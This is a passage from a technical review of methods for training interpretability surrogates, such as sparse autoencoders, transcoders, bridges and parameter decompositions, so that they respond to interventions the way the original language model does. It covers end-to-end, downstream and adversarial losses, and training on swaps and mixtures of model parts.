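- With response matching, upstream errors might vary a between 0.8 and 1.2. The targets then range from 0 to 0.14, which is enough to reveal the backup. Whether the surrogate also gets the full ablation right depends on how well it generalizes from these small errors.
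- With corrective matching, the surrogate sees the same varied inputs, but its target is always the clean output, 0. It learns to ignore a, so training removes the self-repair.

Self-repair and compensation are easy to confuse because in both, a later part makes up for an earlier fault. Self-repair occurs in the original model, so a faithful surrogate should reproduce it, whereas compensation occurs only in the surrogate.

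The reply doesn't justify training on every kind of perturbed input. Errors in upstream surrogates shift activations in directions that no researcher chose, and few people want to know how the original model would respond to those shifts. A sparse surrogate that uses features to fit them has fewer left for normal text and for the edits researchers want to make.

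## Matching downstream behavior

Corrective and response matching change a surrogate's training inputs but still compute the loss from the output of one layer, whereas end-to-end training computes it from the model's final prediction. The argument for end-to-end training is that squared error at a single layer weights every part of an activation equally, including parts the rest of the network does not use.

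### Variation that the network ignores

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A surrogate that can keep only one coordinate will keep the first, because this leaves just 1 percent of the variance unexplained, but it then loses everything the later layers use. Keeping the second would leave 99 percent of the variance unexplained but would not change the network's predictions.

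End-to-end training makes the better choice here. If a surrogate makes a small error e in the activation, the KL divergence of the final output is approximately

½ eᵀFe,

where the matrix F measures how strongly the prediction reacts to each direction. Squared error is just eᵀe, as if the prediction reacted equally to all of them.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a real case in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, the direction with the most variation is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first token of a text. To test whether this direction matters at other tokens, they replaced each activation's component in it with the component from another text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions with the most variation.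 An SAE trained on squared error still reproduced the direction faithfully, and 593 of its features fell in a cluster that points partly away from that direction. An SAE trained mainly on the model's output had only two features in that cluster.

Large directions can also distort the evaluation of SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstructing the dominant direction accurately can hide substantial error in the rest of the activation. But it also reports that the features with large ablation effects are often the ones that rebuild this direction. So the network may depend on the presence of such a direction even where its exact value makes little difference.

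### Three losses for a sparse autoencoder

Braun and colleagues compared three ways to train an SAE S at layer l of a model with L layers. In each case the SAE reads the clean activation h, and the original model's weights stay fixed. All three losses include the sparsity penalty φ‖z‖₁ on the feature values z. The rest of the loss is:

- **Local:** ‖S(h) − h‖²
- **End-to-end:** the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output when S(h) replaces h
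- **End-to-end plus downstream:** the same KL divergence plus (β / (L − l)) Σₖ ‖ĥ(k) − h(k)‖², where k runs over the layers after l

The local loss is clean matching with the activation itself as the target. In the last loss, h(k) is the clean activation at a later layer k, and ĥ(k) is the activation at that layer after the replacement. The constant β sets the weight given to these later activations.

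They trained the SAEs on web text, mostly in GPT-2 small, and each started with 46,080 features. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of the model (layer 6) that worsen its predictions by similar amounts. The last column gives the length of the rebuilt activation relative to the original, excluding the first token.

| Training loss | Active features per token (L0) | Features in use | Cross-entropy degradation | Relative length |
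|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The local SAE needs about twice as many active features, or more, to reach the same performance as the end-to-end SAEs. At equal sparsity, both end-to-end versions degraded cross-entropy less than 45 percent as much as the local SAE did. They seem to need fewer active features partly because they merge fine distinctions. For example, the local SAE had separate features for "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step", while the SAE with the downstream term had features that fire on "by" in many contexts.

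Doubling the local SAE's training data or giving it more features made no noticeable difference, which suggests that it was not simply undertrained, even though end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

Braun and colleagues also checked whether the features had become harder to interpret. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that strongly activated it, and another used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on further texts. For SAEs with similar sparsity, features trained with the downstream term scored the same as local ones. For SAEs with similar cross-entropy degradation, they scored 0.08 higher at layer 2, 0.10 higher at layer 6, and about the same at layer 10. The comparison covered about 200 features per SAE and didn't include the SAE trained on KL divergence alone.

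Some of this success is unsurprising, because the end-to-end SAEs were trained on an objective very close to cross-entropy degradation. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They answer that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for this directly. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict outputs, but it doesn't settle whether the model with the SAE inserted produces them in the same way as the original model.

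### The right answer by another route

Braun and colleagues say the main risk of their method is that the SAE can give the later layers an activation that they process differently from the original activation, even though the layers themselves are unchanged. For example, the SAE might learn a feature that exploits a later layer's transformation, which the model normally uses for something else.

They found signs of this. When they trained the SAE with KL divergence alone, the activations at every later layer were much further from the original model's than with the local SAE, even though the final outputs were about equally good.

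Some of the difference is due to scale. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer, so if an SAE outputs 0.31h instead of h, the next layer receives the same input and produces the same output u. But the stream then contains 0.31h + u instead of h + u, so u is about three times as large relative to the earlier activations. A vector that a researcher adds to the stream would also have about three times the relative size it has in the original model. Braun and colleagues found that normalizing the activations before comparing them greatly improved the match, but the SAE trained on KL divergence alone still had the largest errors.

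Two local SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar features, as did two SAEs with the downstream term, but two SAEs trained on KL divergence alone learned quite different ones. In principle, features could write different directions but still fire on the same tokens. A reader checked this in the comments on a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where most of the researchers worked, and found that the end-to-end features also overlapped much less than the others in which tokens they fired on.

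If two training runs produce different features but the same outputs, the outputs evidently don't determine the features. However, local SAEs are only relatively stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, and only 30 percent of their features matched. The fraction tended to be higher in smaller models, which may be why Braun and colleagues saw good agreement in GPT-2 small.

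Interventions pose a further problem because the matrix F describes how the prediction reacts on ordinary text, and a direction that has no effect there may have one after an edit. In the example with two coordinates, suppose a later layer reads the first coordinate, but only when it exceeds 60. The coordinate's standard deviation is 10, so this practically never happens on ordinary text, and end-to-end training can drop the coordinate without raising the loss. If a researcher then sets it to 80 before the activations reach the surrogate, the original model reacts but the replacement model doesn't. A local surrogate that kept the coordinate would have passed the edit on, so the features that squared error spends on such variation are useful if researchers intend to change it.

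### What the downstream term adds

The downstream term worked fairly well. The SAE trained with it used about half as many active features as the local SAE, yet their errors at later layers were extremely similar. The downstream SAE's features were stable across seeds. Many resembled local features, but another group pointed in very different directions from any local feature. At layer 6 itself, the rebuilt activations were still only 56 percent as long as the originals. At layer 10, where Braun and colleagues set β fifty times lower, they were 32 percent as long. Braun and colleagues also note that the term might bring back some of the unimportant features that end-to-end training was supposed to remove.

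The term compares perturbed later activations with clean ones, so it rewards correcting later activations back to their usual values. It doesn't measure whether the model would respond properly to unusual ones. This causes little trouble with a single SAE, because everything upstream is original and the only error to correct is the SAE's own.

With several surrogates, the effect depends on which of them are still being trained. For the doubling layer described earlier, an upstream surrogate with slope a and a later one with slope b matched the original output whenever ab = 2. Adding a term for the middle value gives a loss proportional to

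(ab − 2)² + β(a − 1)²,

if we use squared error in place of KL divergence. It is zero only when a = 1 and b = 2, the original slopes. But if the upstream surrogate is frozen at a = 0.8, the second term is a constant, and training still gives the later surrogate its compensating slope of 2.5. A sparse surrogate that can't reach a = 1 would leave a similar error for the next one to correct.

In the comments, the researchers recommended being more careful about different computational paths when training several SAEs at once. Bushnaq and colleagues trained whole stacks of transcoders on the final output. Hu and colleagues added KL terms for runs that switch between two models partway through.

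### A short finetune

End-to-end training is also inconvenient. Activations from one text must stay together, so researchers can't shuffle them, and every step requires running the language model to the end and back. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that when six SAEs are trained at a middle layer, obtaining the activations can take up to 48 times as much compute as with the standard method. He proposes to train on squared error as usual and bring in the final output only for the last 25 million tokens, typically between 0.5 and 10 percent of the total. The loss in this last stage is

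½(‖S(h) − h‖² + α · KL).

The constant α is the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence in the current batch, so the two terms always have the same size. Without this adjustment they can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

The finetune reduced cross-entropy degradation by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen compared the finetuned SAEs with SAEs trained on both terms from the start. The finetuned SAEs did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time, but worse with only 20. Finetuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same cross-entropy loss but significantly worse squared error, so keeping squared error in the loss limited the drift in activations without hurting performance.

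Karvonen then tried other ways of reducing the loss:

- He restricted the change in the SAE's weights to rank 2, so that each weight matrix could change along only two directions. This gave more than half the benefit of the full finetune.
- He left the SAE alone and put a small linear map or a small MLP after it. Either gave about 60 percent of the benefit.
- He retrained the language model around a fixed SAE, using low-rank changes to the weights of all its layers. This did slightly worse than the full finetune.

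Adding a linear map or MLP to an already finetuned SAE brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple error that any of these methods can correct.

### Repair or compensation?

This shared error may be partly *shrinkage*. A penalty on the sum of feature values pushes them below their proper size, and scaling them back up would be a real fix. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs that keep a fixed number of features have no such penalty and also improved.

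The overlap in gains doesn't prove that the correction fixes the SAE's errors. Retraining the language model gets nearly the same benefit without changing the SAE, presumably because the model's layers learn to compensate for those errors. This doesn't make the SAE a better description of the original activation, so the different methods could all be learning to hide the same error.

Suppose feature A should raise the next word's score by 2, but the SAE reconstructs A too weakly, so the score rises by only 1.5. Finetuning could restore A to full strength, or it could make up the missing 0.5 through another feature that usually fires along with A. On ordinary text the two solutions look the same. If a researcher removes A from the activation before the SAE reads it, the score in the original model falls by 2. It also falls by 2 with the first solution, but by only 1.5 with the second, because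 the other feature still adds its 0.5.

To test this, researchers could make the same edits to the activation before the SAE, in the original model and in the model with the SAE inserted, and measure how far apart the two responses are, both before and after finetuning. If finetuning removes a real error, the responses should move closer together, including for edits unlike anything in the training text. If it adds compensation, the cross-entropy degradation will shrink while the gap between the responses stays the same or grows.

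Karvonen finetuned one SAE at a time in an otherwise original model, so his SAEs could not learn to correct the errors of other surrogates, as transcoders finetuned in a stack could. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the same kind of finetune can improve transcoders' performance inside the model. Karvonen expects it to help replacement models and circuit analysis too, but didn't test this. A simpler check for a stack is to restore the original upstream layers and see whether the finetuned surrogate still fits its own layer. A surrogate that learned the slope of 2.5 would fail this check.

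The closest thing to such a test in Karvonen's results is RAVEL, a measure in the SAEBench benchmark suite. RAVEL edits features to change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. This measures whether an edit is precise, which isn't quite the same as whether the original model would respond alike. Finetuning raised the RAVEL score of SAEs with a penalty on feature values and lowered it for SAEs with a fixed number of features. Results on the other measures were similarly mixed. SAEs trained on both terms from the start scored notably lower than the others on RAVEL and several other measures, despite similar cross-entropy loss. Karvonen points out that they might still be more faithful, if the model's own representations are more tangled than those that score well on the benchmark.

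### Pruned neurons against transcoders

A trained correction can also change which kind of surrogate looks best. In the comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski described earlier, pruned neurons (only the most active ones in each layer) beat transcoders on KL divergence when given a trained linear map, but still reconstructed worse. Without the map, they did badly on both measures, and their reconstruction error was above 100 percent of the variance, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the neurons probably need the map because Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which the map can easily adjust for.

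If y is the output of the neurons that remain, the corrected output is Wy + b. Training starts with W as the identity matrix, which leaves y unchanged, and runs for 10,000 steps on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. The improvement in KL divergence also appeared in other models. When Shabalin and Piotrowski also gave the correction direct access to the layer's input, reconstruction improved but KL divergence did not.

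The comparison isn't quite even, however. The transcoders weren't finetuned on KL divergence, which Karvonen's results suggest would have helped them. The maps for all layers were also trained together, so one map could learn to correct for neurons missing in another layer. A fairer experiment would give the transcoders the same map and training.

Even so, the two measures disagree. A third, the replacement score used for attribution graphs, was higher for one family of transcoders than for pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but not for another family. A researcher could therefore defend either approach by choosing the measure that favors it.

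Neither reconstruction error nor KL divergence measures faithfulness under interventions. A surrogate can lower its reconstruction error by copying large variations that the model ignores, and it can lower its KL divergence by making errors that cancel on ordinary text. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they care about KL divergence partly because changes to the replacement model should have the same effect as changes to the original, but that they didn't test this.

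Regardless of either score, pruned neurons have the advantage of being parts of the original model, so a researcher can edit the same neuron in both models without translating. But neurons miss some fine-grained concepts. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected a phrase also fired most strongly on it in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. This doesn't establish whether the model itself uses a separate feature for each phrase.

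### Training backwards from the output

End-to-end training gives every surrogate the same distant target. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead pass the target back one layer at a time. Unlike the transcoders discussed so far, each of theirs reads the residual stream before a whole layer and predicts the stream after it. They train these transcoders in two phases.

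In the first phase, each transcoder keeps 64 active features and learns to predict the next activation, h(t+1). Its loss is ‖ĥ(t+1) − h(t+1)‖², where ĥ(t+1) is its prediction. The last transcoder is instead trained on the KL divergence of the final output.

In the second phase, each transcoder may keep only 32 features, and training runs from the last layer to the first. The last one again learns from the final output. Each earlier transcoder then has to predict the *features* that the next transcoder finds in the true activation:

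‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖².

To calculate this, the frozen encoder of the next transcoder reads both the prediction ĥ(t+1), which gives ẑ(t+1), and the true activation h(t+1), which gives z(t+1). An error that doesn't change the encoder's output adds nothing to the loss. So the final output determines what the last transcoder detects, which determines what the one before it must reproduce accurately, and so on. Each transcoder still reads clean activations and has a clean target, so this is a form of clean matching that measures errors by their effect on the next layer's features. It does not train a transcoder to compensate for errors from upstream surrogates.

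Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. They replaced one layer's output at a time and found an average KL divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. On GPT-2 Large, training took 3.2 hours, compared with 8.4 hours for end-to-end SAEs and 2.1 hours for ordinary SAEs.

To separate the effect of the new target from that of extra training, they continued training some first-phase transcoders for GPT-2 Large on the same schedule but with the old loss. Here too, the transcoders that reconstructed slightly better predicted the output worse. Those trained only with the old loss left 13.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.2 percent for the full method, but had a KL divergence of 0.068, compared with 0.046.

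The method is mainly meant to make features easy to follow from layer to layer. Kaneko and colleagues measure the strength of each possible link from the weights alone, with the same kind of dot product used in transcoder circuits. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest links made up 54.5 percent of the total, compared with 32.7 percent for end-to-end SAEs. The researchers could follow a feature for praise, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17.

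Concentrated links are weak evidence by themselves, because the training loss encourages them. Kaneko and colleagues show this with a version that maps one layer's features directly to the next layer's without using the activation. Averaged over the eight models, its five strongest links made up 76.6 percent of the total, compared with 53.7 percent for the normal method, but its KL divergence was 0.185. It also predicted the next layer's feature scores no better than assuming the activation stayed the same from one layer to the next.

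They therefore put more weight on steering and ablation. For steering, they shifted the features at every layer to make the text more positive or negative, or the answers more truthful. The same shift disturbs the output more in some methods than in others, so they adjusted the shift for each method to cause the same KL divergence. Their method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every alternative in 12 of these. Training from the first layer to the last gave weaker steering on all eight models. This makes sense, because each transcoder is then trained to match features that will change when the next one is trained. Ablating the most active features also changed the output more in their method than in end-to-end SAEs (an average change of 0.216, compared with 0.185).

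These results indicate that the features are useful for controlling a model and that its output depends on them, but they don't compare the effects of the same edit in the original model and the surrogate. Training one layer's features to predict the next layer's could also produce a simpler chain of features than the model really has, for instance by connecting two praise features that the original computes separately from earlier words. One could test this by removing the layer-14 praise direction from the original model's activations, running the original layers that follow, and checking whether the layer-17 feature falls as much as the chain predicts.

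## Training on mixed models and on interventions

A surrogate trained on the final output can adapt to the parts around it, as the doubling layer's surrogate did when it learned a slope of 2.5 instead of 2. One remedy is to vary which of the surrounding layers are originals and which are surrogates during training, because a correction that helps in one combination then raises the loss in another.

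### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

Gao and colleagues used this idea to connect their weight-sparse models to an ordinary dense one. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the circuits for simple Python tasks are roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Sparse models are unlikely ever to replace dense models, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach similar ability, but they could still serve as surrogates for existing dense models.

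The surrogate here is a whole second transformer with its own residual stream, so the two models' activations need translating. A *bridge* does this at every location i, just before each attention part and each MLP. Its encoder fᵢ turns a dense activation into a sparse one, and its decoder gᵢ does the reverse. Write hᵢ for the dense model's activation, sᵢ for the sparse model's, and p for the dense model's output distribution. Besides the usual next-token loss, training minimizes three terms:

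- **Translation error:** Σᵢ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), hᵢ), where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target.
- **Dense to sparse:** Σᵢ KL(p ‖ qᵢ). To get qᵢ, the dense model runs up to location i, fᵢ translates its activation, and the sparse model finishes the run.
- **Sparse to dense:** Σᵢ KL(p ‖ rᵢ). To get rᵢ, the sparse model runs up to location i, gᵢ translates, and the dense model finishes.

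Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every mixture of the two models. If each of L parts can come from either model, there are 2^L mixtures. A four-layer model has eight parts (four attention, four MLP), so it has 256 mixtures. The two KL terms cover about 16 of these, the ones with a single switch between models. Gao and colleagues call this a first-order approximation. In calculus, a first-order approximation counts the effect of each change separately and ignores how changes interact. Similarly, training never measures the error of a run that switches twice, from dense to sparse and back.

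For the doubling layer, runs with a single switch between original and surrogate are enough to determine the slopes, even without a target for the middle value. The original slopes are 1 and 2, and the surrogates' are a and b. The output is correct with both surrogates if ab = 2, with the original followed by the surrogate if b = 2, and with the surrogate followed by the original if 2a = 2. Only the original slopes satisfy all three conditions. But if the upstream surrogate can't exceed a = 0.8, the run with both surrogates requires b = 2.5, while the run that starts with the original requires b = 2. With squared error and equal weights, the best compromise is about 2.2, so the downstream surrogate still partly compensates for the upstream surrogate's error.

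(Bridges also allow a change of units. The sparse model could work with values four times as large if f multiplies by 4 and g divides by 4. This does no harm as long as edits go through the bridge too.)

### Two edits carried across the bridge

Gao and colleagues tested whether an edit to a readable part of the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. They hand-picked a channel of the sparse model's activations and measured how its value differed between two prompts. They multiplied this difference by the direction the bridge assigns to the channel, then added the result, scaled by a strength between 0 and 1, to the dense model's activations.

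In one experiment, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers chose a channel at the input to the last attention layer that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. On a prompt containing a double mark, they shifted the channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

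The other experiment gave a weaker result. In Python, a colon follows "while True" but a new line follows "return True". One channel at the input to the last MLP is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", Gao and colleagues shifted this channel towards its value for "while True". The colon's probability rose, but less steeply than the quotation mark's had. They say this is consistent with only a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

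Both experiments used the same small dense model, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. The edits suggest that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses. The researchers report how the dense model responds, but not whether the sparse model responds to the same edit by a similar amount.

### A check on 28 layers

Hu and colleagues used the same two KL terms, which they call a bridging loss, for the surrogates of reasoning training described earlier. Their surrogates write to the same residual stream as the original, so no translation is needed. With 28 layers, about 268 million mixtures are possible, and the bridging loss covers at most 56 of them.

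They then replaced only the first k layers, only the last k, or a single layer, and found that the KL divergence of the output fell steadily as they replaced fewer layers. If later surrogates had been correcting the errors of earlier ones, restoring the original later layers would have removed those corrections and should have made the output worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that each surrogate seems to approximate its own layer.

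Replacing the first k or the last k layers creates one switch between replaced and unreplaced layers, and the surrogates trained on such mixtures. The result for replacing a single middle layer is more convincing because that creates two switches, and the bridging loss never included such runs. However, these surrogates only model the difference between two versions of an MLP, and the earlier version still computes most of the output. A stack of transcoders that replaces whole MLPs would have larger errors to correct.

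### Splitting the weights into removable pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues make their surrogate out of the original's own weights. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of its input with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result. Training keeps the remainder Δ small. There can be more pieces than the matrix being decomposed has rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap, as features do in superposition.

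Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces and a remainder, Δ, add up exactly to the original weights, so the method explains the model by finding which pieces matter for each token. They allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 matrices. About 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token.

A second network outputs a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. A value of 1 means removing the piece would change the output, and 0 means the piece can be removed. A penalty on Σ|g|^p lowers these values. The second network is an eight-layer transformer, wider than the model under study, and it takes all of that model's activations across the whole text as input. Nobody has explained how it works, but it only selects pieces, and the model's own weights still have to produce the output.

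To check the importance values, training multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength between nothing and full, and one with g = 0.6 can fall to 60 percent but no further. The output should stay close to the original's for every choice of r, as measured by KL divergence. Δ counts as unimportant everywhere, so its mask can take any value too.

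### Why any combination has to work

It would be simpler to remove all the unimportant pieces together and check that the output stays the same, but this would miss pieces that cancel each other. If one piece adds 3 to some output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both might be classed as unimportant, although removing either one alone changes the output by 3. VPD has to count both as important.

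Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that passes the simple check perfectly but explains nothing. It has one component for each training text, which produces the original model's output on that text and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A final component, with an importance of 0 on every text, makes the components sum to the original weights. On each training text, removing all the components marked unimportant leaves the correct output. The decomposition is a lookup table, which can be built without looking inside the model.

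If the explanation must also work when any combination of unimportant components is left in, the lookup table is ruled out, because the component invented for one text would interfere with others. This requirement also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of components explains the model's output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should work on both.

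### Random and adversarial masks

The number of possible masks is infinite, so training has to sample them. One loss draws every r at random, which gives a mask spread evenly between g and 1. An earlier version of the method masked either all matrices at once or one at a time, and the two together worked better than either alone. Masking one at a time requires a separate run for each of the 24 matrices. VPD instead draws a random number between 1 and 24 for each token and masks that many matrices, leaving the rest with their original weights. This covers far more mixtures than runs with a single switch, without extra compute.

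Random masks still perturb the output too little. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each contribute to an output, half of them +0.001 and half −0.001, so that they sum to zero. Random masks typically change this sum by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5.

Training therefore adds an adversarial loss. An optimizer adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to maximize the KL divergence, while training adjusts the pieces and importance values to minimize it. To save time, the optimizer keeps one set of r values from batch to batch and takes three ascent steps on each batch.

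With all pieces at full strength and Δ left out, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72 on new text, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Random masks raised the loss to 2.84, which the original had reached after about 27 percent of its training compute. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero gave a loss of 2.94.

For the adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues started a new attack on each batch of 128 texts and let it run for longer:

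| Steps of the attack | KL divergence to the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the attacked model does worse than this uniform model, even though the attack can weaken or remove each piece only as far as its importance value allows.

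### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues think that requiring robustness against every possible attack would be too strict. According to the superposition account, a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given text add a little noise. This noise normally cancels, as in the example with 10,000 pieces. An unlimited attack can keep the noise of one sign and remove the rest, which changes the output even if the decomposition is correct. To pass, a decomposition would have to count all those idle circuits as important, and the explanation would no longer be short.

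Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require each test attack to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch. This makes it hard to exploit noise specific to one text, but a systematic flaw will still show up. The divergence of 25.3 came from an attack restricted in this way, so harmless noise is probably not the whole explanation. They expect that much higher robustness is achievable.

They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is needed, and suggest starting from the edits someone would realistically make. For example, an engineer who wants a model to forget some biology might remove the pieces that matter only in biology texts. The model should then behave as before on everything else. This choice of pieces is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, it would damage only that text. A systematic flaw, however, could spoil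 the edit on many texts.

VPD's pieces also pass through the original model's nonlinear functions, unlike a transcoder's features. This gives VPD an advantage when its inputs change, and its scores vary less between clean and perturbed inputs than transcoders' scores do.

### Training on swaps

Masks and mixtures check that replacing or removing something leaves the output alone. Another approach changes the output on purpose and trains the surrogate to change with it. It goes back to Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, who turned the interchange interventions described earlier from a test into a training loss. In *interchange intervention training*, a network N learns to behave like a simple program C, even after matching swaps in both:

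Σ over b, s of Loss(C with V taken from s, N with Π(V) taken from s), both run on b.

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, V is a variable of the program, and Π(V) is the group of neurons that should hold the same information as V.

Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes v₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and v₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs yes if v₁ + v₂ is more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The program for this task stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another. If v₁ is taken from the input (1, 0) and v₂ from (0, 1), both of the program's variables are true, so it outputs yes, but the network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. A single training update on one such swap fixed all six. No ordinary input produces the values 0.45 and 0.5 together, so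 training on inputs alone could not have corrected this failure directly.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is guaranteed to be a correct abstraction of the network for the swapped variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) relies on the same guarantee for a model of patients with type 1 diabetes.

The best-known result comes from a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test set contained digits in positions where they never appeared in training. An ordinary image network got 99.1 percent of the training puzzles right and none of the test puzzles. After interchange intervention training, it got 93.9 percent of the test puzzles right, and its agreement with the program after swaps on test images rose from 20.6 to 94.9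 percent.

In a task about the logical relation between two sentences, Geiger and colleagues also added training examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences. The network then answered almost perfectly, but its agreement with the program after internal swaps stayed very low, so it had learned the task from the varied inputs without acquiring the program's structure.

### From programs to surrogates

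Here the program is fixed and the network changes to fit it, whereas a surrogate has to fit a fixed network. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained smaller student networks to match a fixed teacher. The teacher was BERT, a 12-layer language model, and the students had six or three layers. At each training step, they chose one student layer at random and replaced its values for 30 percent of the tokens with values from another text. They made the matching replacement in the teacher, then trained the student to predict what the teacher predicted after the swap. This is response matching for interventions, because the target is what the teacher does in the altered state.

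Adding this loss to the standard distillation losses lowered the six-layer student's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.69 to 13.59, or to 13.45 with a further term that matched internal values after the swap. The three-layer student's perplexity fell from 29.51 to 24.85. These scores measure ordinary performance, not how closely student and teacher agree after swaps that weren't in the training data. The students are also just as hard to interpret as the teacher.

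*CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in natural language, uses a training loss that measures the KL divergence between two networks' outputs after matching swaps are made in both. A sparse surrogate could be trained with the same loss.

But it would miss one kind of error that mixtures catch. In the doubling example, each model copies its own middle value from the source input, so after the swap the original outputs 2h for the source's h and the surrogate outputs abh. These agree whenever ab = 2, including for the slopes −1 and −2. Because nothing else feeds into the output, the swap reproduces the normal run on the source. Interchange interventions test which information is in which place, however it is encoded. Passing the surrogate's middle value to the original's next layer would reveal the wrong sign.

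### The target still matters

Training a surrogate under intervention doesn't by itself make it faithful. Steering a model towards one behavior can weaken others, such as its refusal of harmful requests. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aimed to prevent this, rather than to make a surrogate faithful. It replaced one MLP with a transcoder and trained the transcoder while steering its features, using three losses. The first rewarded the desired behavior under steering. The second used KL divergence to keep the steered model's answers to harmful requests close to those of the unsteered original. The third kept the outputs close to the original's with steering switched off.

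The method worked as intended. Each model then got its own steering vector. On harmful requests from three datasets that training hadn't used, the steered original of Gemma 3 4B complied in 42.5 percent of cases and the steered replacement in 14.4 percent. This is an improvement for anyone who wants a safer steered model, but the replacement would be badly misleading as an explanation of the original, because someone who studied it would conclude that steering has much milder side effects than it does. A comparison on ordinary text could easily miss this difference, because the training objective still keeps the replacement close to the original when steering is off.

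Two other methods also choose a target that isn't the original's response:

- *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) adds a loss for interventions to SAE training. It moves the features part of the way from one token's values to another's and penalizes the output for departing from the corresponding mixture of the two outputs. This makes the effect of an edit predictable, but if the original responds along a curve, the loss penalizes the right answer.
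- *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and learns an invertible map f of its activations. It swaps coordinates of f(h) between prompts with and without some feature, maps the result back, and trains f so that the model then shows the feature. Success means that the map can control the behavior. As with the flexible translations discussed earlier, it is weaker evidence that the model itself stores the feature in those coordinates.

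### Which interventions belong in training?

Each method trains on a narrow range of changes. Bridges train on a single switch between models. VPD's masks run from 0 to 1, so training never includes amplified or reversed pieces, although researchers often amplify and reverse transcoder features. Interchange intervention training uses swaps at the locations the researcher has paired.

The prompts matter as much as the type of edit. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues looked for circuits by patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching never changed the name, so the circuits left out the part that copies it. These circuits scored well, but the researchers found them unsatisfying. Training a surrogate on such pairs would not reward it for learning the copying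 step either.

They also found that their circuits performed much better under mean ablation than with values taken from other inputs, and they think some form of causal scrubbing will eventually be necessary. If they had trained on mean ablation alone, a good score on mean ablation would have been little evidence of how the circuits would perform on the harder test.

### When the test was part of the training

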